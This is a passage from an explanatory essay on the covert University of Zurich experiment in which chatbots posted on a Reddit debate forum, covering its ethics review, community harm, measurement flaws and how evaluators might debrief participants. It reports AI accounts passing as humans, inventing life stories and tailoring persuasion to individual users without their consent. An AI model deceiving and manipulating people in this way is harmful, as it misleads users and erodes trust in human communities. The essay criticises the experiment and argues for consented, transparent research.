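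The ethics review didn't prevent these problems. Ho (2025) reports that a university committee reviewed a project of four studies, including one with chatbots in online forums. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee warned the researchers the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions weren't legally binding. The CMV Mod Team reports that the researchers then switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. An evaluator should seek new approval before changing what the AI claims about itself or what it knows about the people it addresses.

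The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter review, including coordination with communities, but described the risks as minimal and the insights as important. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, disagreed that the risk was low. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, according to Retraction Watch. Assessing only the users who received AI comments misses this harm, because everyone on the forum now has more reason to suspect honest human members of being bots. The researchers eventually decided not to publish, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

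The secrecy also made the experiment a poor measurement, because the researchers couldn't ask users who they thought had written a comment without revealing the study. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the researchers didn't control for other bots, trolls, deleted posts or the forum's system of rewarding persuasive comments. The invented life stories would also distort any comparison with ordinary members, since the AI could claim any experience that suited the argument, while an honest person could not. Reddit also removed some of the accounts. If it removed the most obviously artificial ones, the rest would overstate how well AI passes as human.

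The moderators point out that OpenAI instead tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's data. This avoids experimenting on people without their consent, but it can't show whether a new argument changes the original poster's mind. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich experiment unethical but defend experiments that researchers conduct openly and ethically.

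In the Zurich case, the researchers informed the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Evaluators who have participants' consent can debrief each of them directly as soon as the session ends. They should explain who wrote the messages and what instructions the author had, and correct any false claims, since participants may not have spotted them.

Debriefing participants immediately makes long-term effects harder to study. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a study revealed the AI immediately, a follow-up like this would measure the effect that remains after disclosure, which may be smaller than the lasting effect of a covert persuader. An evaluator who has told participants only true things could reasonably wait until the follow-up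 to reveal whether their partner was a human or an AI. If the study has led participants to believe a false label or a false claim, the evaluator should correct it straight away and accept a less informative follow-up.
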